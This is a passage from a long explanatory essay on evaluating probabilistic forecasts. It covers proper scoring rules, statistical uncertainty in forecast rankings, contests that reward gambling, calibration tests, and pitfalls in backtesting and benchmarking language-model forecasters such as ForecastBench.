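|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| 80 or 20 per cent on even-odds events | 0.104 | 0.349 |

Both of these forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the disagreement isn't due to overconfidence.

Paleka and colleagues also say that no amount of skill at very rare events can make up for an inability to distinguish 40 per cent chances from 60 per cent ones. That is too strong unless "very rare" means less than about 1 per cent. Distinguishing 40 from 60 per cent improves the Brier score by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Perfect foresight about 5 per cent events improves it by 0.0475, which more than makes up for missing that 0.01 if there are equal numbers of both kinds of question.

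The same problem affects expected returns. Squared error and the other Bregman functions all reward reporting the mean, but they can rank imperfect predictions differently. Patton imagines two forecasters of a quantity that depends on two independent signals. One forecaster sees a signal that moves the quantity up or down by 1, each half the time. The other sees a "crisis" signal that lowers it by 5 and occurs 5 per cent of the time. Both use their signals optimally, yet some Bregman functions that give more weight to errors at low values rank the crisis forecaster higher, and some that give more weight to errors at high values rank the other forecaster higher.

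Patton found reversals in real forecasts of US inflation too. Under squared error, forecasts by Federal Reserve staff beat those from a survey of professional forecasters, which beat those from a survey of consumers. The rankings changed under a Bregman function that penalised errors in one direction more heavily. Chance may explain part of the change, since there is only one historical record, but the comparison shows that a published ranking can depend on the choice of score.

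### Choosing a score

Patton concludes that evaluators should announce the exact score they will use, rather than just ask for "the mean" or "a probability". The choice of score also affects what a model learns when it can't represent the truth. In one of Patton's examples, the true relationship is a curve but the forecaster fits a straight line. A Bregman function that gives more weight to low forecasts produces a flatter line than squared error does, and it fits better at the low end. An agent whose features can't represent the true expected return faces the same trade-off, and the error it trains on determines where its predictions will be poor.

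Evaluators should choose the score before they see the results. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends this because someone who chooses afterwards can pick a score that makes a favoured forecaster win. It adds that if a decision-maker knows how harmful different forecast errors would be, the score should reflect that.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe several ways to do this, including scores that give more weight to high-impact events and scores derived from a decision-maker's utility function. But a score can be too specialised. Suppose the robot only carries glass, so its owner's threshold is always 0.002. A score that puts all its weight on that threshold measures exactly the losses the owner cares about. It is proper, but not strictly proper, because predictions of 0.01 and 0.9 both make the robot drive slowly, so they get the same score. If the robot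 later carried pillows, the owner couldn't tell from those past scores which predictor to use.

When users have different thresholds, it's better to compare predictors at each threshold separately. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) describes a corresponding test for forecasts of means and other single-number summaries, which checks whether one forecast beats another under every score that rewards an honest report. Palmer and Richardson, for example, compared two systems at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that predicted whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day in Europe in summer 2014. One system made a single high-resolution forecast, and the other ran an ensemble of simulations and used the share that predicted rain as the probability. The ensemble was more useful at every cost-loss ratio they plotted, so the choice between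 proper scores hardly matters here. For users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was no better than the long-run frequency of rain.

An average over thresholds is still a convenient summary. Murphy showed in 1966 that averaging economic value over all cost-loss ratios gives the Brier skill score. Palmer and Richardson average again over rainfall amounts, which gives a skill score based on the CRPS. They call this score perhaps the simplest single measure of a forecasting system's overall value for decisions. Averaging is reasonable for a weather service with many kinds of users, but less so for a robot that faces the same decision every day.

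Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. Reporting both scores would show that they rank A and B differently, although agreement between two scores doesn't prove that one predictor is better at every threshold. Patton warns against averaging several measures, because the average can hide a forecaster's advantage on the one that matters.

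In one special case, choosing what to predict also determines the ranking. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) considers forecasts of shares that add up to one. If the target is the average defined by Fisher–Rao distance, every score that rewards an honest report gives the same ranking. But someone still has to choose which kind of average to forecast, and according to the paper, there is no preferred way to use the data to make that choice.

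Another approach is to measure the decision directly. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) defines the value of prediction as the reduction in expected loss when a decision-maker uses what it observes to predict what it can't. In the paper's example, a self-driving car sees a truck brake in the next lane, possibly because a hidden vehicle is cutting in. If the car reacts to the truck but ignores what the braking implies, it changes lanes and has an expected loss of 0.02. If it predicts the hidden vehicle's behaviour, it stays in its lane and has an expected loss of 0, so the value of prediction is 0.02. But a car that never looked at the truck would also stay in its lane and have an expected loss of 0, so prediction here only undoes the harm from reacting badly to the truck.

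### Is there a score for accuracy itself?

Some philosophers want a score that measures the accuracy of a person's beliefs independently of any decision. According to Levinstein, James Joyce used such scores in 1998 to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because if they don't, some other set of beliefs is more accurate whatever happens. For example, if someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, their squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. Assigning 0.5 to each gives a lower total of 0.50 either way.

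This argument fails with some natural measures. Levinstein imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total of 1. Absolute error therefore favours the person who thinks that no colour will be drawn. Strictly proper scores avoid this, but Levinstein doubts that the idea of accuracy alone can justify using only those scores.

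Infinitely many scores are strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions, both published in 2010, that only the Brier score satisfies. Another set, by Williams and Pettigrew, allows every continuous strictly proper score that is the sum of scores for individual propositions. McCutcheon observes that the Brier score is the most popular, but that many researchers implicitly accept several scores.

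Fallis and Lewis argue that the Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy because it can get worse when someone rules out a false hypothesis. Suppose a detective gives 10 per cent to the guilty suspect and 45 per cent to each of two innocent ones. An alibi then clears one of the innocent suspects, raising the detective's probabilities to about 18 per cent for the guilty suspect and 82 per cent for the remaining innocent one. The Brier score, summed over the three suspects, worsens from 1.22 to 1.34. The logarithmic score improves from 2.30 to 1.70, because it depends only on the probability given to the guilty suspect.

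Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, replies that Fallis and Lewis's conclusions are "somewhat hasty". The cost-loss model also suggests a defence of the Brier score. A police force that arrests anyone whose probability of guilt is above 70 per cent would have arrested nobody before the alibi, but would arrest an innocent person after it. The alibi was good evidence, but it made this decision worse because the detective initially suspected the wrong people. Whether that counts as a loss of accuracy depends on whether accuracy includes how the detective divides probability among the innocent suspects.

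Levinstein thinks no single score is right for everyone, because the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to face and can differ from one belief to another. For the chance that a house will burn down, the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, so the score should behave somewhat like the logarithmic score near zero. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no practical effect, so the logarithmic score is too severe there. The decisions a person faces are a good reason to choose one score over another, but they won't satisfy philosophers who want a measure of accuracy independent of practical consequences.

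Another dispute is about whether beliefs should get credit for near misses. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield says Oddie has argued that no proper score can value closeness to the truth in this way, and argues that one can. Much depends on how strictly "valuing closeness" is defined. The CRPS is strictly proper and takes distance into account, but it doesn't reward every shift of probability towards the truth. Suppose a wall is four steps away, and a robot gives probability one half to two steps and one half to five. Its CRPS is 0.75. If it moves the first half from two steps to five, that half is one step off instead of two, but its CRPS worsens to 1. The robot is now certain that the wall is more than four steps away, and if it relied on that prediction, it would drive four steps and hit the wall.

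## How much does a good record prove about the predictor?

Under a proper score, the better predictor does better on average, but a real record is a single run of outcomes, so luck affects it. Suppose two predictors answer questions about events that each have a true chance of 0.6. One always says 0.6 and the other always says 0.5. The second has a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. The first scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, so it beats the second by 0.09 six times in ten and loses by 0.11 four times in ten. Its average lead is 0.01 per question.

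The lead on any one question varies far more than that. Its standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.098, almost ten times the average lead. Over n independent questions, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.098/√n. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a gap of 0.01, that requires

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.098}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

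With 20 questions, the predictor that always gives 0.5 beats the better predictor about 24 per cent of the time and ties with it another 16 per cent. With 100 questions, it still wins about 13 per cent of the time. Even with 384 questions, the better predictor's lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

Real contests can be just as inconclusive. In a summer 2026 contest on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. So the result is almost no evidence that the professionals are better, though it doesn't show that the teams are equal either. The professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025 was statistically significant.

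### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 384 assumes that the questions are independent. Often they aren't, because a single event, such as an election, can decide dozens of them. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide only as much evidence as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 384 questions are worth about 19, and no number of questions would be worth more than 20.

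Recent forecasts about AI seem to have had this problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September.

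A big reason Todd's own forecasts were too slow was that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and Todd often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. Someone who bet on the faster trend would have done well on several questions by making one correct guess. The forecasts didn't all fail together, though, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

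If forecasters share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them measures their error more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Statisticians can correct for some kinds of dependence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two predictors' scores by a standard error that accounts for correlations between score differences close together in time. This matters for a robot that predicts ten steps ahead, because it makes several predictions before it sees the outcome of the first, and a single wall may affect them all. But the test can't correct for an event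 that affected the whole record, because the record contains only one such event.

### Contests that reward gambling

Shared causes also give contestants a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine that someone secretly tosses a fair coin before a contest. If it lands heads, every event in the contest has a chance of 2/3, and if it lands tails, every event has a chance of 1/3. A forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed should say 1/2 each time. Two gamblers instead bet on the coin, one by always saying 2/3 and the other by always saying 1/3. Their expected logarithmic scores are:

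| Forecast | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but can expect to come second whichever way the coin lands. In contests of 100 questions, the honest forecaster would win about 4 per cent of the time and each gambler about 48 per cent.

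In a contest held in September 2024 about events in 2025, many answers would have depended on the US presidential election, so a forecaster could have gambled on one candidate winning. Paleka and colleagues say it's unclear whether language models gamble like this, but some people do. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than give the best answer to each question.

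Gambling can improve a player's chance of finishing near the top even when the questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the exact probability distribution behind every question. Against 30 other players, honest reporting put this player in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2 per cent, and distorting two raised it to 17.3 per cent. The two higher figures are the best results from many distortions they tried, so the true gains are probably a little smaller. Distorting a forecast worsens the player's average score but makes the score more variable, which helps because a player needs an unusually good score to finish near the top.

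In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, skilled and honest forecasters reached the top five less often than any other group, including unskilled forecasters. The most successful group took their answer closest to 50 per cent and changed it to 0 or 100 per cent at random.

Contest rules can cause other distortions. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open's version of the Brier score was improper, because it weighted each forecaster's score by the share of the question's lifetime they had taken part in. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, those two weeks count as the question's whole lifetime, but if it doesn't, they count as only 2/52 of it. During those weeks, a forecaster who reports p has an expected penalty of

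$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

which is lowest when p is about 74 per cent. The score becomes proper if the weights use the question's planned lifetime instead.

Forecasters can also improve their records by avoiding hard questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect any question with a true chance between 20 and 80 per cent to worsen it, even if they know that chance exactly. A comparison is fairer if everyone answers the same questions.

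To discourage gambling, Sempere and Lawsen suggest asking more questions, or awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. More questions won't help if they all depend on the same hidden event, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Suppose there are three long contests like the one above, each with its own secret coin. To beat the honest forecaster overall, a gambler has to guess all three correctly, which has a one in eight chance.

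The forecasts have to be made on different dates and cover events on different dates. Forecasts made in September 2024 about 2025 and about 2026 would both depend on the same election.

Scoring predictors over several periods gives less protection against lucky gamblers when there are many contestants. If eight gamblers each chose a different one of the eight possible sequences of guesses, one of them would be right every time and beat the honest forecaster. Even without deliberate gambling, the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky. If 100 equally good predictors took the same test and their luck was independent, the best score would be about 2.5 standard errors better than their skill would earn on average. Testing the winner again on new questions gives a fairer estimate of the winner's skill.

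### Judging forecasts only after something dramatic

People often don't ask whether forecasters saw something coming until it has happened. The delivery robot from the previous section tips over on 1 per cent of its trips. If its owner checks the predictions only after a fall, a predictor that always assigns a fall a probability of 0.01 gets a Brier score of 0.98, while one that always assigns a probability of 1 gets a perfect 0.

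Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and show that it also affects predictions of quantities. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know in advance and a larger random part. The perfect forecaster predicts the known part, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
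|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the overall mean | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Outcomes in the top 5 per cent usually got there partly by chance, which nobody could have predicted. On those cases the perfect forecast is too low by about 1.4 on average, and the extremist's is too high by only about 1.1. The extremist loses this advantage when the random part is small enough, because extreme outcomes are then mostly predictable.

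The same mistake can have serious consequences outside simulations. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. In a smaller example from *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a shop reviews its forecasts only on days when it runs out of strawberries by midday, so the forecasts seem too low even if they are well calibrated.

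Lerch and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to cases with extreme outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because a proper score generally becomes improper when its weights depend on the outcome. Evaluators can instead give extra weight to particular thresholds in the CRPS, for example by counting only thresholds in the top 5 per cent of the range of outcomes. This score is still proper and covers every case, so a forecaster who predicts an extreme outcome on an ordinary day gets a higher, and therefore worse, score. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

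### Passing a test with no knowledge

Even a long, independent and complete record may not show that a predictor knows anything, depending on what the record is tested for. The robot that always said 0.5 was perfectly calibrated, although it couldn't tell a wall from open space. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that if it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is as well calibrated as one who gets every day right.

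A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated only if it rains half the time. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that there is a forecasting method that will be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather, without any knowledge of what produces the weather. Hart reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that they had trouble publishing the result because journals replied that it "cannot be true".

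The method has to choose its forecasts partly at random. Suppose an opponent, the "rainmaker", controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Each forecast then differs by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. A random forecast prevents this as long as the rainmaker has to choose the weather before seeing the draw, even if the rainmaker knows everything else, including the method and the odds.

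Hart treats this as a game. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could easily be calibrated by announcing the probability of rain under that strategy, rounded to one of N allowed values. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers two-player games with finitely many strategies in which players may choose at random. It implies that the forecaster also has a single random strategy that does equally well against all of the rainmaker's strategies. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points.

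The proof doesn't show how to make the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain that the forecaster can do it by making new errors offset old ones. Suppose a forecaster uses multiples of 10 per cent, and the 40-per-cent forecasts have had too many wet days so far, while the 50-per-cent forecasts have had too few by the same number. The forecaster then tosses a fair coin to choose between 40 and 50 per cent.

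If it rains, a forecast of 40 per cent adds 0.6 to the surplus and a forecast of 50 per cent takes 0.5 off the shortfall, so the total error grows by (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05 on average. If it stays dry, a forecast of 40 per cent takes 0.4 off the surplus and a forecast of 50 per cent adds 0.5 to the shortfall, so the total error again grows by 0.05 on average. Spacing the forecasts more closely makes this growth smaller.

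If the surplus and shortfall aren't equal, the forecaster can adjust the odds of the coin. There is always either a forecast with no accumulated error or such a neighbouring pair, because there can't be too few wet days among the 0-per-cent forecasts or too many among the 100-per-cent forecasts. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it offsets past errors without predicting the weather. They also show that the forecaster doesn't need randomness if the test blends nearby forecasts smoothly instead of treating 69.9 and 70 per cent as unrelated.

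A stricter test than calibration may not expose an ignorant forecaster. Sandroni showed in 2003 that such a forecaster can pass a much wider class of tests, and others have since extended the result. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) sets out the conditions under which this holds. Before seeing any data, the forecaster submits a theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. The test must be very unlikely to reject the true theory, whatever the truth is. Its result must also depend only on the outcomes and the theory's forecasts along the history that actually occurred. An ignorant forecaster who knows such a test in advance can choose a theory at random in a way that will very probably pass, whatever the outcomes are.

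This works for much the same reason as before. A forecaster who knew the true process could pass by announcing it, so every process has a theory that passes. A version of the minimax theorem then shows that a single random choice of theory works for every process. Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that tests that use the whole theory have the same weakness if every acceptance comes after a finite amount of data. Any test with a deadline for its verdict meets this condition.

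### Tests that are harder to pass

Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. It depends partly on what the forecaster's theory would have predicted after histories that never occurred. The true theory passes with probability one, while any random method of choosing theories fails on a set of sequences that is large in a topological sense but may still be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that the test is likely to catch an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. The test also requires a complete theory, which a human forecaster can rarely provide, though a computer program could at least be run on invented histories.

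Another option is to restrict which theories a forecaster may submit. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. The test uses only actual forecasts and outcomes and still resists manipulation, but it doesn't suit weather, where a wet day makes the next day more likely to be wet.

The theorems also don't account for how much computation a forecaster needs. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to manipulate. The ordinary calibration test lacks this protection, because a forecaster can pass it with little more than a running tally and coin flips.

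Instead of a test, an employer could offer a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that such a contract can attract experts and deter charlatans when the experts can acquire more information. Learning makes the contract more valuable to experts, even when they would otherwise be most reluctant to accept it.

The most practical response is to compare forecasters with each other. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that groups days by the combination of forecasts made. If it rained on 80 per cent of the days when one forecaster said 80 per cent and another said 50, the second forecaster fails, even if their 50-per-cent forecasts are calibrated overall. A true expert always passes, and when one is present, an ignorant forecaster can pass only for a topologically small set of processes. *A Cardinal Comparison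 of Experts* (2019) instead compares the probabilities that two experts gave to the full sequence of outcomes, which amounts to comparing their total logarithmic scores. If none of the forecasters is an expert, though, a comparison can only identify the least bad one.

Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, similarly recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, because it also rewards resolution, which the coin-tossing method doesn't guarantee. But a forecaster can get resolution from someone else's forecasts. Foster and Hart give a simple procedure that corrects the calibration of another person's forecasts as they arrive, which in the long run improves the Brier score by the size of the original calibration error. Someone who knows nothing about the weather could therefore beat a badly calibrated meteorologist by seeing each of the meteorologist's forecasts first and correcting it.

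## What goes wrong when language models are scored on real events?

Language models can give probabilities for elections, wars and share prices. The cleanest way to score them is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and then wait. But a question about next year's election takes a year to settle, and by then developers have usually replaced the model. So researchers often use backtesting. They pick a past date, ask the model about events after that date, and score its answers immediately. This is a fair test only if nothing available to the model reveals or implies what happened after the date.

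Paleka and colleagues examined several published backtests and found that models could often get clues about the outcomes that weren't available beforehand. They don't prove that any particular model scored well for this reason. A flaw that helped every model equally would leave their ranking unchanged, but it would still make it unfair to compare them with people who made their forecasts before the events.

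### Questions that give away the answer

Suppose researchers in 2025 test a model on a question from 2021, which asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. They already know the answer is no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

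Paleka and colleagues found that some questions in a dataset published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 reveal their answers just by being included. The dataset contains only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could not have resolved to "no" until 2036, so its inclusion meant the answer was yes. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10 per cent were trivial for a similar reason.

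A model's average score can change noticeably even if it can answer only a small share of the questions without forecasting. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.20 and then gets perfect scores on a tenth of the questions this way, its average falls to 0.18. In late 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* a gap of the same size, 0.02, between the best language model and superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions.

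Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the time of the test. But this leaves fewer questions, and some researchers have instead had language models write them from news articles. The news mostly covers things that happened, so the answers tend to be "yes". One question, from a dataset by Dai and colleagues, asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of that dataset is similarly specific, though they call this a subjective judgement.

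To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones. It had no news articles and was too old to know what had happened. It still got more than 80 per cent of the yes/no questions right, compared with 50 per cent for always giving the same answer. On questions with four possible answers, it got up to 80 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When they generated new four-option questions with better models and prompts, its accuracy fell to 55 per cent, still far above chance. On yes/no questions that people had written for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55 and 59 per cent right, respectively.

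### Leaks from searches and training data

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one AI forecasting system, describes search as arguably the most critical part of forecasting. A backtest therefore usually includes a search engine that is supposed to return only pages from before the chosen date. Paleka and colleagues found that these date limits are unreliable, partly because websites update pages without changing the publication date. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, with a limit of September 2024. One result was dated January 2024 but mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October.

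A search can leak information even if every page it returns was written before the date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The search engine probably ranked those pages highly because people later became interested in the institute. A model that sees such results could guess that something important was about to happen there.

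Some researchers filter out pages that mention later events, but this can also make the test too easy. Suppose an article wrongly predicted that a company would survive, and its publisher later added a note about the bankruptcy. The filter removes the article, so the model isn't shown a misleading prediction that a forecaster at the time might have read. It's safer to search a fixed archive of old news with a simple ranking method that uses no information from later events.

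The outcome may also be in the model's training data. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date after which a model's information may be outdated, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave a cutoff of October 2023 for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

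A model's release date is a firmer limit on what it can know, as long as the developer doesn't later add news to its instructions. But using this date leaves less time for events to resolve before a newer model replaces the one being tested. The test then has fewer questions, most of them about the near future, and a model that answers these well may not be good at predicting events a year away.

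### Borrowed forecasts and unbalanced questions

Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. A model can match the crowd's accuracy by looking up the price. Bastani and colleagues found that when ForecastBench showed market prices to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its predictions correlated with them at 0.994. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the price openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

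The choice of questions can also distort a score. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a table of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and unrest. All of these follow one of two templates, such as whether a country will have more riots in the next 30 days than its 30-day average over the previous year. The table overstates their influence, because questions from data series, including ACLED's, make up only half of a model's overall score, and questions from markets make up the other half. The market questions are also skewed towards certain topics. Of the 914 from Polymarket, where people bet real money, 468 are about sport.

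### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A person or an AI tool has to decide how each question turned out, and sometimes gets it wrong. These errors are called label noise. Paleka and colleagues cite mistaken or disputed decisions on Polymarket, and an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent when an AI search tool decided the outcomes.

Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and evaluators record the wrong outcome 5 per cent of the time. They record "yes" if the event happens and they get it right, or if it doesn't happen and they get it wrong. The probability of a recorded "yes" is

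$$(0.01 \times 0.95) + (0.99 \times 0.05) = 0.059$$

The score depends on the record, so a forecaster who knows that the true chance is 1 per cent does better by reporting 5.9 per cent:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (true) | 0.0579 | 0.281 |
| 0.059 | 0.0555 | 0.224 |

Both scores are still strictly proper for the recorded outcome, but no longer for the event itself. Recording errors distort the logarithmic score more because a single error can add a very large penalty. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 0.01 per cent chance scores 9.2 if someone wrongly records that it happened.

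This isn't only a problem for very rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If η is the share of outcomes that evaluators get wrong, a forecaster who knows every true probability improves the logarithmic score by never reporting less than

$$t = \frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}$$

or more than 1 − t. With an error rate of 5 per cent, these limits are about 9 and 91 per cent, and the expected score improves from 0.550 to 0.545. Paleka and colleagues don't propose a corrected score, because the correction would depend on how the errors arise in each dataset.

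### Checking predictions against each other

Evaluators can't score a prediction about 2035 until 2035, but they can check immediately whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a government a 30 per cent chance of falling by June and a 20 per cent chance of falling by December. A government that falls by June has also fallen by December, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one of the two probabilities must be wrong by 5 percentage points or more.

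A trader could make money from this inconsistency. The trader sells the model a bet for 30p that pays £1 if the government falls by June, and buys one from the model for 20p that pays £1 if the government falls by December. This leaves the trader 10p ahead, and if the June bet pays out, the December bet does too and covers the cost.

Other consistency checks use different rules of probability. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100 per cent. If a candidate has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and a tax cut has a 50 per cent chance of passing if she wins, there should be a 20 per cent chance of both. According to Paleka and colleagues, language models are not very consistent.

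A failed consistency check shows that at least one prediction is wrong, although it may not show which. Passing is much weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because a model that wrongly assigned a very high probability to a war starting next month could still work out the consequences perfectly and pass every check. Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding faults in long-range predictions, where there are no outcomes to score yet.

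### Live tests in 2026

Live tests ask about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak. Each design still has weaknesses:

| Test | Other pitfalls it avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Models of different ages can be compared after adjusting for difficulty | Copied prices, narrow questions, human forecasts from 2024 |
| Metaculus seasonal tournament | Bots can't copy the professionals, who answer the same questions | Few shared questions, mostly about the near future |
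| Betting on a market | Copying the price earns nothing | Luck, and people mostly report their successes |

ForecastBench releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Models that join at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 questions where the price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

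Questions from data series have no market price, so ForecastBench uses everyone's scores to jointly estimate how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, who made their predictions in July 2024, so the comparison depends on models that took part in between. Suppose superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a newer model beats the older one by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The method would rate the superforecasters and the newer model as equal, which is right only if the older model would have done equally well, relative to the others, on both sets of questions.

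In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues had projected parity for November. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

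Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week later, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, though they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but it is right that the test didn't show the superforecasters at their best.

Dominus used data up to August 2026 to test whether the leading systems were just copying market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price that ForecastBench had shown them. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was significantly more accurate than the price. But Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Both had attracted attention before Dominus ran the tests, so they weren't just the luckiest of 527 entries.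 They probably add some information beyond the price, although the evidence isn't strong.

Weaker models score much higher when they are given the market price. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without it and scored them on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always saying 50 per cent scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying it exactly.

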